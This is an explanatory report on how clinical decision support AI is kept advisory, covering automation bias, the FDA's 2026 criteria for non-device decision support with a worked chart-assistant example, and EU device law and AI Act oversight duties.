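# Clinical decision support AI: how its output stays advisory, and what governance requires of those who use it

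## What clinical decision support is, and what it means for its output to be advisory

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient to inform that patient's care. Prescribing systems warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations long before anyone called such software AI. Newer tools estimate the chance that a patient will fall ill, propose possible diagnoses, or answer typed questions about the medical record. People also use the term more broadly. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cites a definition that includes documentation templates, standard sets of orders and general reference material.

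Hospitals adopt most of this software on the understanding that it advises and a clinician decides. An output is advisory if it affects care only when a clinician judges it and chooses to act on it. It is autonomous if it determines or carries out a step in care without a clinician's judgement on that case. Law, hospital policy and the assignment of blame after an error all depend on this distinction, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as judging an output.

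AI tools are now common in US medicine. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), found that 72% had taken up at least one of 17 listed uses of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. These figures are self-reported, and the AMA changed its questions between rounds, so comparisons between years call for caution. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the share who use AI in their practices as 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

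Much of that use is also only indirectly connected to decisions about patients. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, while about 28% used AI to summarise charts and 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in the European Region of the World Health Organization (WHO) deploy AI diagnostics, but only one in 12 has a strategy to govern them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*.

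### A rule, a predictor and a language model

A doctor orders propranolol, a beta-blocker, for a patient whose record lists asthma, and a warning appears. The software has checked the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and diagnoses, using a table that people compiled from drug labelling and the medical literature. When it finds a matching line, it displays the text that goes with it. Because people wrote every step, the same record produces the same warning each time, and a pharmacist can trace any warning to the line that caused it. Failures can also be traced, either to an out-of-date table or to a patient record that doesn't mention the asthma.

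A risk score works differently, because an algorithm derives the rule from data. Developers collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and the algorithm searches for the numerical weights that best reproduce those outcomes. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. In logistic regression, a simple and common form of predictor, the software multiplies each of the patient's values by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, *s*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A total of −2 gives a risk of about 12%, and a total of 0 gives 50%. More complex predictors replace the sum with functions of thousands or millions of parameters, which no clinician could follow term by term.

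Once the developer has fixed the weights, the same inputs give the same score. That score may still be wrong for a particular hospital, because the weights reflect the patients and practices of the places that supplied the data. Somebody also has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alert, and a threshold that misses fewer cases will usually produce more false alarms.

The third tool answers questions. A clinician types "Has this patient ever reacted to contrast dye?" and gets a sentence or two back. The software typically gathers passages from the patient's record and adds them to the question. A language model then writes the answer, using what it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until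 the answer is complete.

The tool accepts open-ended questions because its input is text and its task is to continue that text, so nobody has to define the question in advance. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) contrasts this with earlier medical AI. The FDA had by then approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks, whereas the newer models can take on tasks they were not explicitly trained to do.

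The same question can bring different answers because the software often picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, and one different word early on can change everything after it. A developer can make the software take the most probable word every time, which removes most of this variation. The answer can still change with the phrasing of the question, the passages chosen from the record, or the version of the model.

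A language model's errors are also harder to spot than a faulty table entry. WHO points out that a false answer looks just like a true one, because training rewards text that resembles fact. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites research in which both patients and clinicians overestimated confident, well-phrased answers. It adds that in a long patient chart, last week's critical finding can be hard to pick out among diagnoses and drug lists that are years out of date. The design it proposes uses a rule-based core for the clinical logic, on the ground that the core's behaviour is reproducible and auditable, and limits the language model to checking the core's output against the patient's circumstances. Many products mix the types similarly, so a hospital may need to ask which part of a tool produced a given output.

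### Advisory by intended use, by procedure and in effect

People who call an output advisory may mean any of three things, and each rests on different evidence.

An output may be called advisory because of its intended use, meaning that the labelling, marketing claims and design present it as something for a clinician to consider. US device law relies largely on intended use. The FDA interprets one of the four statutory criteria that separate non-device CDS from medical devices as covering software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence a health care decision" without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement. A regulator can assess intended use from documents before any hospital has installed the product. But those documents show only the maker's purpose, and a hospital can depart from it, for instance by setting a score that was sold as advice to trigger an order automatically.

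They may instead mean that nothing happens until a clinician acts. The hospital's configuration shows whether this is true, because it sets what the software has permission to do, whose signature an order needs, and where a draft is held. Several US health systems have used language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and no draft reaches a patient until a clinician sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of this kind of drafting. In the pilots that ran in real clinics, clinicians made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. That much editing is fair evidence that somebody read the drafts, although an edit could be as small as a changed greeting.

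A requirement to click or sign covers only outputs that appear on a screen. When a risk score stays below its threshold, no alert appears and the clinician has nothing to accept or refuse. The score still affects care if staff rely on alerts to identify deteriorating patients. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and the FDA includes in it both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared.

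In the most demanding sense, output is advisory only if the clinician actually judges it. She compares it with what she knows or can find out about the patient, and has a realistic chance of catching and rejecting it if it is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. The framework measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone does not count. A label or workflow diagram cannot establish that output is advisory in practice. That requires examining what clinicians do with outputs, especially the wrong ones.

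A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings can differ. A hospital licenses a chart assistant labelled with an instruction to verify every answer against the record. The assistant cannot write to the record by itself, so a doctor must accept the text and sign the note. One afternoon, a doctor preparing a 74-year-old man for a lumbar puncture asks whether he takes an anticoagulant, a drug that would make bleeding around the spine more likely. The assistant correctly answers that his medication list contains none, but he does take one. A cardiologist started him on apixaban the week before, and this is recorded only in a scanned letter. The doctor, who still has many patients to see, accepts the answer and signs the note, and the procedure goes ahead.

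The output was advisory in its intended use and in procedure, since nothing went ahead without her signature, but not in effect. She would have clicked the same way whether the answer was right or wrong, and to tell the difference she would have had to read through the chart, the work the hospital bought the assistant to spare her. Seniority is only a partial protection. In a simulated mammogram-reading study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, very experienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Gaube and colleagues say badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

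Conversely, software can be a medical device and still be advisory in practice, because its legal status doesn't determine how clinicians use it. Under US law, software that analyses scans is a medical device however modestly its maker describes it. But a radiologist who reads the image first and consults the software afterwards may check its output more closely than clinicians check any chart summary.

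### The parties, and the rules that bear on them

The developer makes or supplies the tool. For products that contain a language model, WHO divides this role in two: a developer trains the general-purpose model, and a "provider" adapts it or builds it into a product. A single company, or a health system with enough expertise, may do both. The deployer is the hospital or practice that puts the tool into use and chooses the setting, the thresholds and the staff who see the output. The clinician receives the output and answers for the decision. Clinicians are not only doctors, since the FDA's definition of a health care professional includes nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and other licensed, registered or certified practitioners. The patient bears the consequences, often without knowing that a tool was involved. WHO wants patients to be told, but concedes that they may be unable to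 refuse once AI is routine and no alternative is easily available.

Six bodies of rules bear on these parties, and no one authority administers them all.

- Device law determines whether a tool is a medical device and, if so, what its maker must demonstrate to a regulator.
- Health-record certification sets technical requirements for electronic record systems, through which clinicians meet much of their decision support.
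- Privacy law limits who may use and share identifiable health information; the main US statute is HIPAA, and WHO warns that staff who enter patient details into a chatbot may be breaking it.
- Anti-discrimination law forbids health providers within its scope to treat patients worse on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, which matters when a tool performs worse for one group than for another.
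- Professional liability law settles whether a clinician, and often the hospital too, must compensate a patient whom careless treatment has harmed.
- Voluntary frameworks from professional bodies, standards organisations and WHO have no legal force of their own, though a purchaser can write their terms into a contract.

The European Union has its own device and privacy laws and a general statute, the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

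WHO's contribution to the voluntary frameworks began in 2021 with six principles for AI in health: protecting autonomy; promoting well-being, safety and the public interest; ensuring transparency and intelligibility; fostering responsibility and accountability; ensuring inclusiveness and equity; and promoting AI that is responsive and sustainable. As part of protecting autonomy, WHO states that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, which comes close to requiring that outputs be advisory in effect. Its 2024 guidance applies the principles to large multi-modal models, its term for language models and similar models that also handle images and other data.

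WHO advises deployers to keep a model out of settings for which its training data make it unsuitable, tell users plainly about known risks and errors, and in some circumstances suspend a tool even where no law requires it. It says a deployer that ignores a clear warning should be held responsible for the resulting harm. WHO also wants health workers trained to avoid automation bias, and it asks governments to require independent post-release audits of models used on a large scale, with published results broken down by age, race and disability.

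The 2024 guidance describes models several generations old, so its technical parts are dated, but WHO does not appear to have replaced its advice on clinical use. WHO's web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists the guidance alongside the 2021 principles, and the newer report that WHO (2026) announced in September deals with the ethics review of health research.

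## Deciding whether a tool is a medical device under US law

Whether a decision support tool is a medical device determines how much a regulator has checked it before it reaches a hospital. US law defines devices mainly by purpose. A product, including software, is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless a provision excludes it. By that definition, most clinical decision support would be a device.

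In December 2016, Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medical products. The section excludes five kinds of software function from the definition: administrative support, general wellness, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of test results, and decision support for health care professionals. The decision support exclusion, at 520(o)(1)(E), applies only to functions that meet all four of its conditions.

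The law classifies each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. Suppose a record system includes a drug-interaction checker that meets the four conditions and an image analyser that doesn't. The FDA can regulate only the image analyser, but it may consider how the checker affects the analyser's safety.

The statute gives little detail, so makers and hospitals work from the FDA's interpretation. After drafts in 2017 and 2019, the FDA issued its first final guidance on 28 September 2022. The law firm Akin Gump, in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), judged that it significantly narrowed the exclusion compared with the 2019 draft. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee,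 argued that the agency had added conditions with little basis in the statute.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. On 29 January it reissued the new version to delete some leftover references to time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may satisfy the statute in another way.

### What being a device entails

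The U.S. Code sorts devices into classes according to how much control they need to be reasonably safe and effective. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker must get clearance by showing the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. The maker must also register with the FDA and run a quality system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and changing the product and handling complaints. After release, the maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and may have to recall the product.

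None of this applies to non-device CDS. A hospital that buys it can't assume the FDA has reviewed it, and device law doesn't require the maker to report failures.

MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which includes language models. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by keeping to administrative work or established guidelines. A maker therefore has a strong commercial reason to design its product to meet the four criteria, and a hospital has reason to check whether the product meets them.

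### Criterion 1: no images, signals or patterns

Software fails the first criterion if its maker intends it to analyse medical images, the raw signals a laboratory analyser uses to calculate a result, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body, such as electrocardiogram (ECG) leads. The FDA regulated such software for many years before the Cures Act, and the exclusion does not change that.

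Whether software is a medical device depends largely on whether it handles raw data or results already derived from that data. Non-device software may use a radiologist's written report describing a suspicious lesion, but not the mammogram itself. It may also use a potassium level of 4.0 from the patient's record, but software that calculates this level from the analyser's electrical response is a device.

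The FDA treats a series of readings from equipment that measures the body as a pattern, whether the readings are "multiple, sequential, or repeated". In 2026 it added that readings taken at separate moments, such as routine vital signs at different visits, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. It acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, and its examples show roughly where the line falls. One laboratory glucose result is medical information, while glucose readings taken every 30 minutes from a continuous monitor are a pattern. Software may interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, but repeated measurements of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, over 24 hours are a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings are also a pattern even if the software takes them from the patient's record, which means that a tool that reads only the record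 can still fail the criterion.

### Criterion 2: medical information

Under the second criterion, the software may use medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. Early commentators found the overlap with criterion 1 confusing. *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, criticizes the statute for using the word "analyze" both to exclude software from the device definition and to keep it in. The FDA deals with the overlap by treating the criteria as complementary lists of inputs, where criterion 1 lists what is forbidden (images, signals and patterns) and criterion 2 lists what is permitted (medical information).

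For information about a patient, the agency's benchmark is the kind of thing clinicians might discuss with each other or with the patient when making a decision. The 2026 revision loosened this, so information that people don't commonly discuss may still qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care and a clinician can understand it in context. Other medical information has to resemble peer-reviewed studies and guidelines, in that it has been independently verified as accurate and reliable and omits nothing material.

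Software can fail criterion 2 by using data whose relevance has not been established. The FDA gives the example of a cardiovascular risk predictor that adds genetic variants with no established bearing on the prediction. The predictor also fails criterion 1, because the FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns.

### Criterion 3: a recommendation to a professional

Under the third criterion, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers does not meet this criterion, even if the advice is modest.

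The FDA interprets "recommendations" as information and options. Lists of possible treatments, lists of options in order of priority and lists of next steps to consider after a hospital stay all qualify. Familiar kinds of decision support, such as drug-interaction warnings, screening reminders and summaries of patient data, also qualify. Software that produces a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive does not, because the FDA considers that it goes beyond supporting the clinician's judgement.

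That reading creates a difficulty when only one recommendation is sensible. According to the insurer Medmarc, in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option, which could force a developer to add options just to meet the requirement. The 2026 guidance addresses this through enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce requirements that still apply in law. Software that gives a single specific output still fails criterion 3 and is still a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other three criteria.

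Some industry summaries blur the difference between the statutory exclusion and the FDA's enforcement policy. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, describes the agency as having relaxed criterion 3 to "more explicitly permit" single recommendations. Medmarc correctly says that the software would still "technically qualify" as a regulated product. The difference matters to a purchaser because Congress would have to amend the statute to withdraw the whole exclusion, whereas the FDA can revise an enforcement policy much more easily, as it did in January 2026. A vendor that relies on the policy also can't accurately describe its product as "not a medical device".

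The guidance illustrates the policy with pairs of functions that differ in one respect. The FDA explained these pairs to manufacturers at an online town hall in March 2026 and published the transcript as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), show which criterion each changed version fails. Every function in the left-hand column below fails criterion 3 but falls under enforcement discretion, assuming it has only one clinically appropriate output.

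| Function the FDA does not intend to regulate | Changed version it does intend to regulate | Criterion the change fails |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of an event in the next 24 hours | 4 (independent review) |
| One antibiotic, suggested from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infection | 1 (excluded inputs) |
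| Draft summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image | 1 (excluded inputs) |
| The same draft summary and diagnosis | Uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources | 2 (medical information) |
| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | Pathway for acute back pain after an injury | 4 (independent review) |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 (independent review) |

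In the antibiotic pair, both versions may give the same advice, but only the second analyses spectroscopy data, which are measurements of how a sample absorbs or emits light. A clinician can check a suggestion based on symptoms and past prescriptions against her own knowledge of the patient, but she can't check a spectrum by looking at it.

The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" is ambiguous. For a cardiovascular risk score, it seems to refer to the form of the output, since a patient has one estimated risk and a list of alternatives would be meaningless. At the town hall, the FDA said that a single score falls under the policy where providing one is clinically appropriate. For an antibiotic, the phrase seems to refer to the medicine, and many infections have several reasonable treatments. The same software could then meet the condition for one patient but not for the next.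 Another of the FDA's examples suggests a possible solution, in which diagnostic software lists several diagnoses when several are plausible and gives a single one only when the alternatives are highly improbable.

### Criterion 4: a basis the clinician can review

The fourth criterion comes closest to the question of whether an output is advisory in practice. The software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that "it is not the intent" that she rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

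- its purpose, the professionals meant to use it and the patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- how the developer built the algorithm, for example from a statistical model, an expert panel or machine learning
- what data the developer relied on, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients and whether the developer kept the data for building the algorithm separate from the data for testing it
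- the results of clinical validation, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or varies widely
- with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

Complexity and trade secrecy do not justify leaving these things out. In 2026 the FDA added that the software should present the information without overloading the user, with whatever matters most to the decision first and further detail available on request. It also noted that some developers may need usability testing with clinicians to find out whether the presentation works.

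In the FDA's mammogram example, the software is a device because the doctor isn't told enough to judge its output. It reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options for the doctor to consider. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The list of options satisfies criterion 3, the decision isn't urgent, and the labelling identifies the users and patients. But the doctor can't tell which items from the record the software considered or which of them most influenced the result. The doctor also lacks details such as how the training cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, and so can't judge whether the results apply to the patient.

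Two other examples differ in much the same way. In one, which is non-device CDS, the software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, gives the doctor the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In the other, the software ranks treatments for depression by a similar method but neither provides the reports nor identifies the best-matching studies, and the FDA treats it as a device. A developer could therefore take a product outside device law by improving its labelling and display, without changing the algorithm, or bring it under device law by removing an explanation in an update.

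Software that supports time-critical decisions fails criterion 4, however much it discloses about the basis for its recommendations. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to examine that basis, and that automation bias increases under this pressure. Its example is software that analyses information in the record to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection, and sounds an alarm. The inputs may be ordinary medical information, so the software can satisfy criteria 1 and 2. It fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and criterion 4 because the alarm supports an urgent decision. The enforcement discretion policy doesn't apply, because it covers only software that meets every criterion except the third.

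The 2022 guidance counted urgency against software under both criterion 3 and criterion 4. The 2026 version considers it only under criterion 4, but this change alone affects few results because a function must meet all four criteria. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls the revisions incremental. *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a DocNotes blog post, argues that they meaningfully expand what sophisticated software can do without oversight. Cooley's description fits the criteria, whose statutory wording is unchanged, but the policy on single recommendations supports the blog post's view because in practice it frees a common and commercially valuable type of product from premarket review.

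### A chart assistant, criterion by criterion

The chart assistant described earlier answers clinicians' typed questions about a patient's record. It is a useful test case because none of the guidance's examples accepts open-ended questions. Suppose the maker sells it to hospitals for doctors and nurses on general wards. A doctor planning a scan asks, "Has this patient ever reacted to contrast dye?" The assistant replies that the patient developed hives after a CT scan in 2019, and links to the entry.

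The assistant meets criterion 1 as long as it reads only text and individual results. It may use a radiologist's report or a cardiologist's written comment on an ECG, but the maker must keep it from opening the scan or the ECG trace. If it also interprets a table of hourly oxygen readings to find signs that a patient is deteriorating, it is doing what the FDA describes as analysing a pattern. The contrast question doesn't involve that kind of analysis.

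On criterion 2, the allergy list and the old note are medical information about a patient. The language model, however, learned from a very large body of text that nobody has verified line by line. If an answer draws on that general training, the maker will struggle to show that it comes from accepted sources, and the FDA's radiology example fails for this reason. It is safer to confine answers to the record and to named guidelines that the software retrieves and cites. The contrast answer comes entirely from the record, so it meets the criterion.

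The assistant's answer to this question clearly meets Criterion 3. The user is a professional, and the answer summarizes patient data, which the FDA lists among the functions that satisfy the criterion. The answer reports a past reaction and leaves the choice of scan to the doctor.

Criterion 4 is harder to meet. At the town hall, the FDA said that software built on a language model may meet it if the software sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The link helps a good deal, because the doctor can open the entry and read it in seconds. The maker should also supply the general disclosures, including how well the assistant performed in testing and for which kinds of record. That may be difficult if the maker built the product on another company's model and knows little about how that model works.

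Each answer should also list what the assistant couldn't read. In the lumbar puncture case, a notice that the assistant had not searched scanned documents would have given the doctor the missing-input warning the FDA recommends. An explanation written by the language model is a poor substitute, because the model produces it by the same process as the answer.

With those disclosures, and with labelling that keeps the assistant out of emergencies, the contrast question leaves it outside device law.

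Later the same doctor asks, "Is this patient developing sepsis?" The assistant reads the temperature, the white cell count and the nursing notes, and replies that sepsis is likely. The inputs may all be ordinary medical information, so the assistant may still meet criteria 1 and 2. But its answer fails criterion 3 because it is a specific diagnostic output, and criterion 4 because it concerns a condition that can kill within hours. The FDA's sepsis example involves an automatic alarm rather than a doctor's question, but the result is probably the same, because both of the agency's reasons apply equally to a typed reply. If the maker intends the assistant to answer such questions, that function is a device, and the FDA's policy on single recommendations doesn't cover it.

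Questions about treatment fall between these two. When asked which antibiotics suit a patient with a mild, non-urgent infection, the assistant can satisfy criterion 3 by listing options with the relevant guideline. If it names only one drug, it fails that criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when that drug is the only appropriate option and the assistant meets the other criteria.

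Whether an assistant is a device depends on the use its maker intends, so one doctor typing a question about sepsis doesn't make it one. A sales demonstration of the sepsis question, or a "check for sepsis" button, would be strong evidence that the maker intends that use. A maker that wants to stay outside device law could design the assistant to answer such questions by showing the relevant results alongside published criteria, without drawing a conclusion. Telling users in the manual not to ask such questions would be much weaker evidence of the maker's intention if the software readily answers them. A hospital that writes its own software, or adds a sepsis prompt to someone else's, has to examine its own intentions in the same way.

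The statute would let the FDA regulate the sepsis function and leave the chart search alone. This distinction is easy to apply to a product with separate modules, but much harder when a single model answers everything typed into one box. The guidance doesn't cover how to divide such a product into functions. A maker in doubt can ask the agency to classify its product through a formal 513(g) request, or seek earlier feedback through a Q-Submission.

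### Where the criteria are weakest

Criterion 4 depends on whether the maker intends clinicians to rely primarily on the software, so a product can meet it even if most of its users accept every suggestion unread. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) identified a version of this problem soon after the Act passed: decision support makes the expertise of the best doctors available to others, who are likely to rely on it more heavily than the best doctors would. One product with one label could be advice for a specialist and, in effect, the decision for a newly qualified doctor. DocNotes adds that explanations will vary in quality and that clinicians will over-rely on software even when it explains itself.

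The FDA's answer starts from the statute, which refers to intent. The agency also has little else to go on when it must classify software before sale, because nobody has yet used the software in practice. The FDA says it may request usability evidence when it doubts that a function meets criterion 4, which gives it some access to what clinicians do. But at the town hall it said it had no specific recommendations on what testing would be enough, so a careful maker has no standard to aim for.

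Section 520(o)(3) lets the government bring an excluded software function back under device law if it finds that use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Before issuing a final order, it must publish the finding and the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. In making the finding, it must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice. These factors relate more closely to actual reliance than criterion 4 does. But makers of non-device software have no duty to report failures to the FDA, so the evidence for such a finding may be slow to reach the agency.

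"Time-critical" has no definition. A prediction of cardiovascular events over the next 24 hours does not qualify as non-device CDS, but estimates for 90 days and one year after a transplant do. The FDA also counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying the period the prediction covers. At the town hall, the FDA said that not every prediction about the next 24 hours is disqualified, and that software is not automatically a device because it is used in an acute care setting or for an intensive care patient. Alerts can qualify as non-device CDS if the clinician has time to consider the basis for them.

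There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. The agency is asking whether the clinician has time to review the recommendation, and that depends on the decision as well as on the number of hours. A nurse might have an hour to consider a warning that a patient may fall during the night, but only a minute to consider one about a failing heart. A fixed cutoff in hours would be easier to apply but would misclassify some functions. Without one, makers and hospitals have to infer the boundary from examples, and two careful readers could classify the same deterioration score differently.

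The exclusion does not cover software for patients, however clearly it presents the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's reason is that the statute refers to health care professionals. The same list of treatment options can therefore be non-device CDS when shown to a doctor and a device function when shown to the patient. The agency says it supports wider access to decision support for patients, and it refers makers to its existing policies, some of which relax enforcement for low-risk tools. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew one of those policies, its guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software, on 7 January 2026. The decision support guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists that document. General-purpose chatbots are currently outside the agency's remit, MedTech Dive reports, although many people ask them about their health. A company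 that designs a careful tool for patients may therefore face more regulation than one whose chatbot answers the same questions without a stated medical purpose.

The line between informing and directing a clinician is also unsettled. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA describes directiveness as a continuum and suggests that specific, personalised output can direct someone even without words such as "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA asks for comments on the paper, which does not change the criteria.

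The FDA cites little evidence for its view of urgency. Its guidance gives a single reference for the claim that automation bias increases when people have to act fast, a 2004 paper by M.L. Cummings, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The claim is plausible, and the FDA says that its recommendations on criterion 4 also draw on its experience of evaluating decision support. Urgency also matters regardless of automation bias, because a clinician with no time to read an explanation can't benefit from one. The assumption that a clinician who has time will review the software's reasoning is weaker. Reading a mammogram is not an emergency, yet the very experienced radiologists in the simulation by Dratsch and colleagues were right far less often when the suggestion was wrong. The FDA's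 disclosure list makes an independent review possible, but the criterion does not require anyone to do one.

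## Laws that require a person to make the decision

The FDA's criteria classify software largely by what its maker intends it to do. Other laws regulate the decision itself, either by naming who must make it or by limiting what software may decide without a person. Most of these laws apply whether or not the software is a medical device. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose oversight duties apply to most clinical tools through medical device law.

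### European device law has no exemption for advice

Like US law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device by its maker's intended purpose, and its list of medical purposes includes diagnosis, prediction, prognosis and treatment. It has no counterpart to the exclusion Congress enacted in 2016, so software that only informs a doctor can still be a device. The Court of Justice of the EU reached that result under the older device rules in *Snitem*, a 2017 case about French prescribing software. It held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it never acts on the body. In the US, software that gives such warnings can fall outside device law.

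Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of a software device, which determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

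The maker of a device in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. Makers of most class I devices certify their own products. Few decision support tools can take this easier route, because almost all medical device software is in class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

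European law would therefore treat the chart assistant from the previous section differently. European guidance excludes software that only stores or transmits records or performs a simple search, so a word search for "contrast" would not be a device function. An assistant that reads several notes and composes an answer about a past reaction does more than that, and a doctor will use the answer to choose a scan. Its maker would have only a weak argument that this is still retrieval. The sepsis answer would clearly be a device function, probably in class IIb or III because a wrong answer could lead to a death. Links to the source entries, which help greatly under the FDA's fourth criterion, would not exempt either function from European device law.

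### Oversight under the AI Act

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess it. Under Rule 11, a notified body must assess most decision support, so most AI decision support is high-risk. The Act divides human oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, under the text published in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

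- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for people to act on
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

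The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

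"Authority" and "support" may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. A junior doctor arguably lacks authority if every override needs a consultant's permission, and a nurse who receives forty alerts in a shift arguably lacks support. The Act defines neither word, and Article 26 lets the hospital organise its own staff and resources.

Neither article requires a clinician to judge each output before it affects a patient. The Act does require a similar check for remote biometric identification, where a deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That rule does not cover sepsis scores. A hospital could in principle comply by having one trained person supervise the outputs and step in when something looks wrong.

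There is a case for letting the provider match oversight to risk, as the Act does. If the law required users to confirm every drug warning, they would probably often click by reflex. Under the Act, the provider's instructions for use bind the hospital. If the instructions require a doctor to confirm each result against the patient's record, a hospital that skips this step breaches Article 26. A purchaser should therefore read the oversight instructions before signing and check that its wards can follow them.

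National authorities may fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies, which may include hospitals, can be fined.

### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the makers and users of AI medical devices. Under the original Act, the duties for AI in regulated products would have started on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 August 2028. The new date covers most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

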